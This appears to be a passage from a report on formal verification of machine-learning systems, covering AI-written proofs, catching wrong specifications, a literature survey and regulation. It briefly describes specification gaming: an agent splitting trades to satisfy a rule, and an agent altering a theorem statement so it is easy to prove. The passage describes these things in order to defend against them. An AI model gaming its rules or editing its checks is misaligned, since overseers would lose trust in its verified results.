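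*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the same distinction with the example of a physicist who could typically write a program to steer a rocket but could not write down how they recognise their own mother. It proposes extracting the part of a network's knowledge that can be written as code and verifying that code.

The third step, from specification to program, is the weak one because some answers are easy to check but hard to find. A hospital can state in a few lines that a staff rota must cover every shift and give nobody more than 48 hours a week, yet finding such a rota for 500 nurses may be very difficult. A network could propose rotas, and a simple program could accept or reject each one. The step does hold for tasks like reading an X-ray, because nobody has a specification of that kind for them.

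When verification has to rely on partial specifications, these can mislead if a system optimises for them. Dalrymple and colleagues point to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A rule that tracks harm well in ordinary use can fail when a system searches for ways to satisfy it, as an agent might by splitting a large trade into small orders.

Bensalem and colleagues go further and hold that existing work cannot achieve provable guarantees for safety-critical systems with learned parts. They reason that such systems work in open environments, that their tasks have no specification, that the networks are too large for verifiers, and that failures in them are too easy to find for anyone to believe in a perfect one. The quantity they want to control is the generalisation error:

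G = the sum of p(x) over all inputs x where N(x) ≠ f(x).

Here N is the network, f gives the right answer and p(x) is the probability of meeting x in use. They split G into three parts. One comes from imperfect training and another from the choice of network design, and more work can reduce both. The third, the Bayes error, remains even for the best possible model. If two patients have identical records and only one of them will respond to a drug, no network given only those records can predict both outcomes correctly.

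This argument is conclusive for correctness on a whole task, where the most anyone can promise is a rate, but it does not extend to every property. It depends on the lack of a specification, and a narrow enough property can be specified. For example, no unavoidable error prevents a network from keeping every dose under a limit. VerSAILLE and *Vancomycert*, both later than the 2023 paper, contain proofs of this kind, each relative to a model of the environment.

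A developer is better protected with both a proof and the statistical guarantee that Bensalem and colleagues prefer than with either alone. The proof can cover the wrong property, and the statistical guarantee depends on p, so it can cover the wrong population.

### Proofs for about a dollar

Until recently the labour of writing proofs was a separate obstacle, and AI has removed much of it. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a benchmark of 1,007 short Rust programs, each with a specification reviewed by experts. When the benchmark appeared in May 2026, the best of ten models, GPT-5.5, could prove 13.95% of the programs correct at the first attempt with the Verus tool. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems about them in Lean, in a run that took 35 hours. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost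 $1.20. The two results are not a clean comparison of models, because the October run used a different proof system and allowed up to 40 submissions per theorem. The researchers work for Asymptotic, which makes the prover.

One of the programs reverses the digits of a number and returns 0 if the result does not fit in 32 bits. It repeatedly takes the last digit off the input and adds it to the end of the output. After two rounds on 1,234, the input is 12 and the output is 43. Like the dosing proof, its proof needs an invariant. The AI chose the statement that continuing the loop from the current input and output gives the answer the specification requires. From 12 and 43, that answer is 4,321. The proof shows that each round preserves this statement and that the loop ends.

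An agent may fill in only the proof. A program checks that the theorem statement matches the original character for character and that the proof adds no axioms, since an agent that could change the statement could make it easy to prove.

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would eventually take over this work. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) argues that careful review and testing of specifications matter more now that AI writes the proofs.

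GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable specification for only 48.31% of the VeriContest problems. Newer models may do better, but Serbanuta and colleagues did not attempt that task. They translated the experts' specifications into a form their prover could use. Tests confirmed 658 of the 1,007 translations. AI agents reviewed all 169 whose tests could not finish. No test could settle another 178, and the agents reviewed only a sample of 40 of these. The agents found no errors, but about one translation in seven had neither a completed test nor a review. A program rather than an AI made most of the translations, which lowers the risk of errors.

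In *Safeguarded AI*, the ARIA programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann argues that as proofs become plentiful, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must then audit carefully. Some of the choices in a specification are not technical. Patients and doctors, for example, should decide how much risk of kidney damage is acceptable for a better chance of curing an infection, and Ammann wants ways for the people affected to take part in such decisions.

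Making proofs easier to write still helps with learned systems, mostly in the parts around the network. Sirman and colleagues chose a one-compartment drug model to keep their Rocq proof manageable. If an AI can write the proof, there is less reason to keep the model simple, and a more accurate one becomes practical. A verifier must still be able to handle the condition on the network, so AI provers remove only part of the constraint on the choice of model.

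In autumn 2026, the *New York Times* reporter Cade Metz described how start-ups and large laboratories are building AI to verify ordinary software. One of the founders is Clark Barrett, who co-wrote both Reluplex and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Metz cautions that even a verified program may behave unexpectedly, because designers cannot anticipate everything that happens once people use it.

### Catching a wrong specification

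Several recent projects look for errors in the specification. VeriContest includes deliberately wrong answers that a good specification must reject. Google DeepMind did something similar when it verified parts of Signal, the encrypted messaging protocol. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, DeepMind's AI found no new flaws in four weeks. When the team tried old versions with known flaws, the proofs failed, which is good evidence that the specification excludes at least those flaws. A hospital could test a dosing rule in the same way, by checking that it rejects networks known to give dangerous doses.

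Amster and Baker (2026), in *claimcheck*, check a formal statement by translating it back into English. One AI model translates the statement without seeing the original requirement, and a second model judges whether the translation and the requirement mean the same thing. Their benchmark has 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four languages, including Lean and Rocq. In the trading example, a rule that had lost its "10%" would be translated as "no order may exceed the firm's capital", and a reader would notice the difference. An ambiguous requirement is harder to catch, because a formula that uses any of its possible meanings could be translated as "10% of available daily capital".

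Evidence from outside the proof can also expose a mismatch. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on AI agents that wrote a large collection of proved security software. The prover accepted a defective encoder for the encryption scheme FrodoKEM because the encoder's specification did not match the published standard. The paper suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications alongside the prose, so that developers don't each have to translate it. Financial regulators could in principle do this for a rule on order limits, although many of their rules leave the limit to the firm's judgement.

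AI systems can write specifications too. *Specula* (2026) describes a system that does this without human help to model-check system software, and its developers argue that even unreliable agents can produce reliable specifications. Such agents have working code to read, whereas the weights of a credit network don't state what its designers intended.

Results are weaker for agents that follow instructions in ordinary language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translation into logic usually produces well-formed statements, but that these often have the wrong meaning, so a proof based on them risks false assurance. It also cites a study in which blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to agents completing their tasks safely. Training models to translate better is also difficult. *AuXSpec* (2026) points out that specifications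 in Lean are hard to grade with test cases, because deciding whether a general statement agrees with one example can itself require a difficult proof.

### Forty-six studies in five and a half years

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, searched four digital libraries for peer-reviewed studies from 2020 to June 2025 that applied formal methods to machine learning. Of 916 papers, 46 met their criteria.

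| Application | Studies |
|---|---|
| Neural networks that control a system | 11 |
| Policies trained by reinforcement learning | 5 |
| Perception, such as recognising objects in images | 5 |
| Networks with low-precision numbers | 4 |
| Recurrent networks, which process sequences | 4 |
| Several learning agents acting together | 2 |
| Image segmentation | 2 |
| Convolutional networks | 2 |
| Networks with noisy inputs | 2 |
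| Numerical prediction | 2 |
| Seven other topics, including chatbots and 6G networks | 1 each |

Most of these categories are types of model rather than applications, and none is healthcare or finance. Their absence does not mean that nobody works on them, because the search required terms such as "safety-critical", which papers on credit scoring rarely use. Newcomb and Ochoa also excluded preprints and all work on cybersecurity, including network attacks and malware.

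Many of the studies used small benchmarks and did no testing in a real setting. Nearly all applied formal methods only after training had finished. Of the 46 studies, seven explicitly discussed their limitations, six did so in part and 33 did not. A hospital or bank that reads such a paper for guidance will often have to work out for itself what the proof leaves out.

### What regulators and standards ask for

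Ammann writes that a proof's value is limited by who is willing to act on it. A regulator who receives a manufacturer's proof needs good reason to believe that it applies to the version on sale. The manufacturer may also want to prove its claim without revealing the network. Vehicle's fingerprint of the network file is a simple way to address the regulator's need, but it cannot show which file a device is running.

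Long-standing safety standards, such as IEC 61508 for electronic systems and DO-178C for aircraft software, were developed to address malfunctions, but a learned model can cause harm without malfunctioning. Bensalem and colleagues point to a newer standard for cars, ISO 21448, which covers hazards from limited performance or an incomplete specification. They add that current standards give only high-level principles for learned components and do not specify methods.

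In its 2002 guidance on software validation for medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes verification from validation. Verification checks whether the software meets its specified requirements, and validation checks whether those requirements fit the users' needs. A machine-checked proof can be used for verification, but validation takes clinical evidence.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices focuses on data, measured performance across patient groups and monitoring after release. A proof could support an application but not replace that evidence. The FDA also lets manufacturers describe future changes to a model, along with the tests each new version must pass. Rerunning a verifier could be one of those tests, which would suit proofs well because each one covers a single set of weights.

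The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness and AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, take measures against inputs designed to fool the model. Article 15 does not prescribe a method, so a robustness proof or testing may serve as evidence. Software that detects attacks will often fall outside these duties because, under the Act's preamble, components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components of critical infrastructure.

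The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for credit scoring and August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard published in 2023, sets out how to select and apply formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It gives a company and its auditor a common procedure for the kind of claim that verifiers handle most often. Because it covers only robustness, it does not help them choose a safe limit for a drug or a fair rule for a loan.
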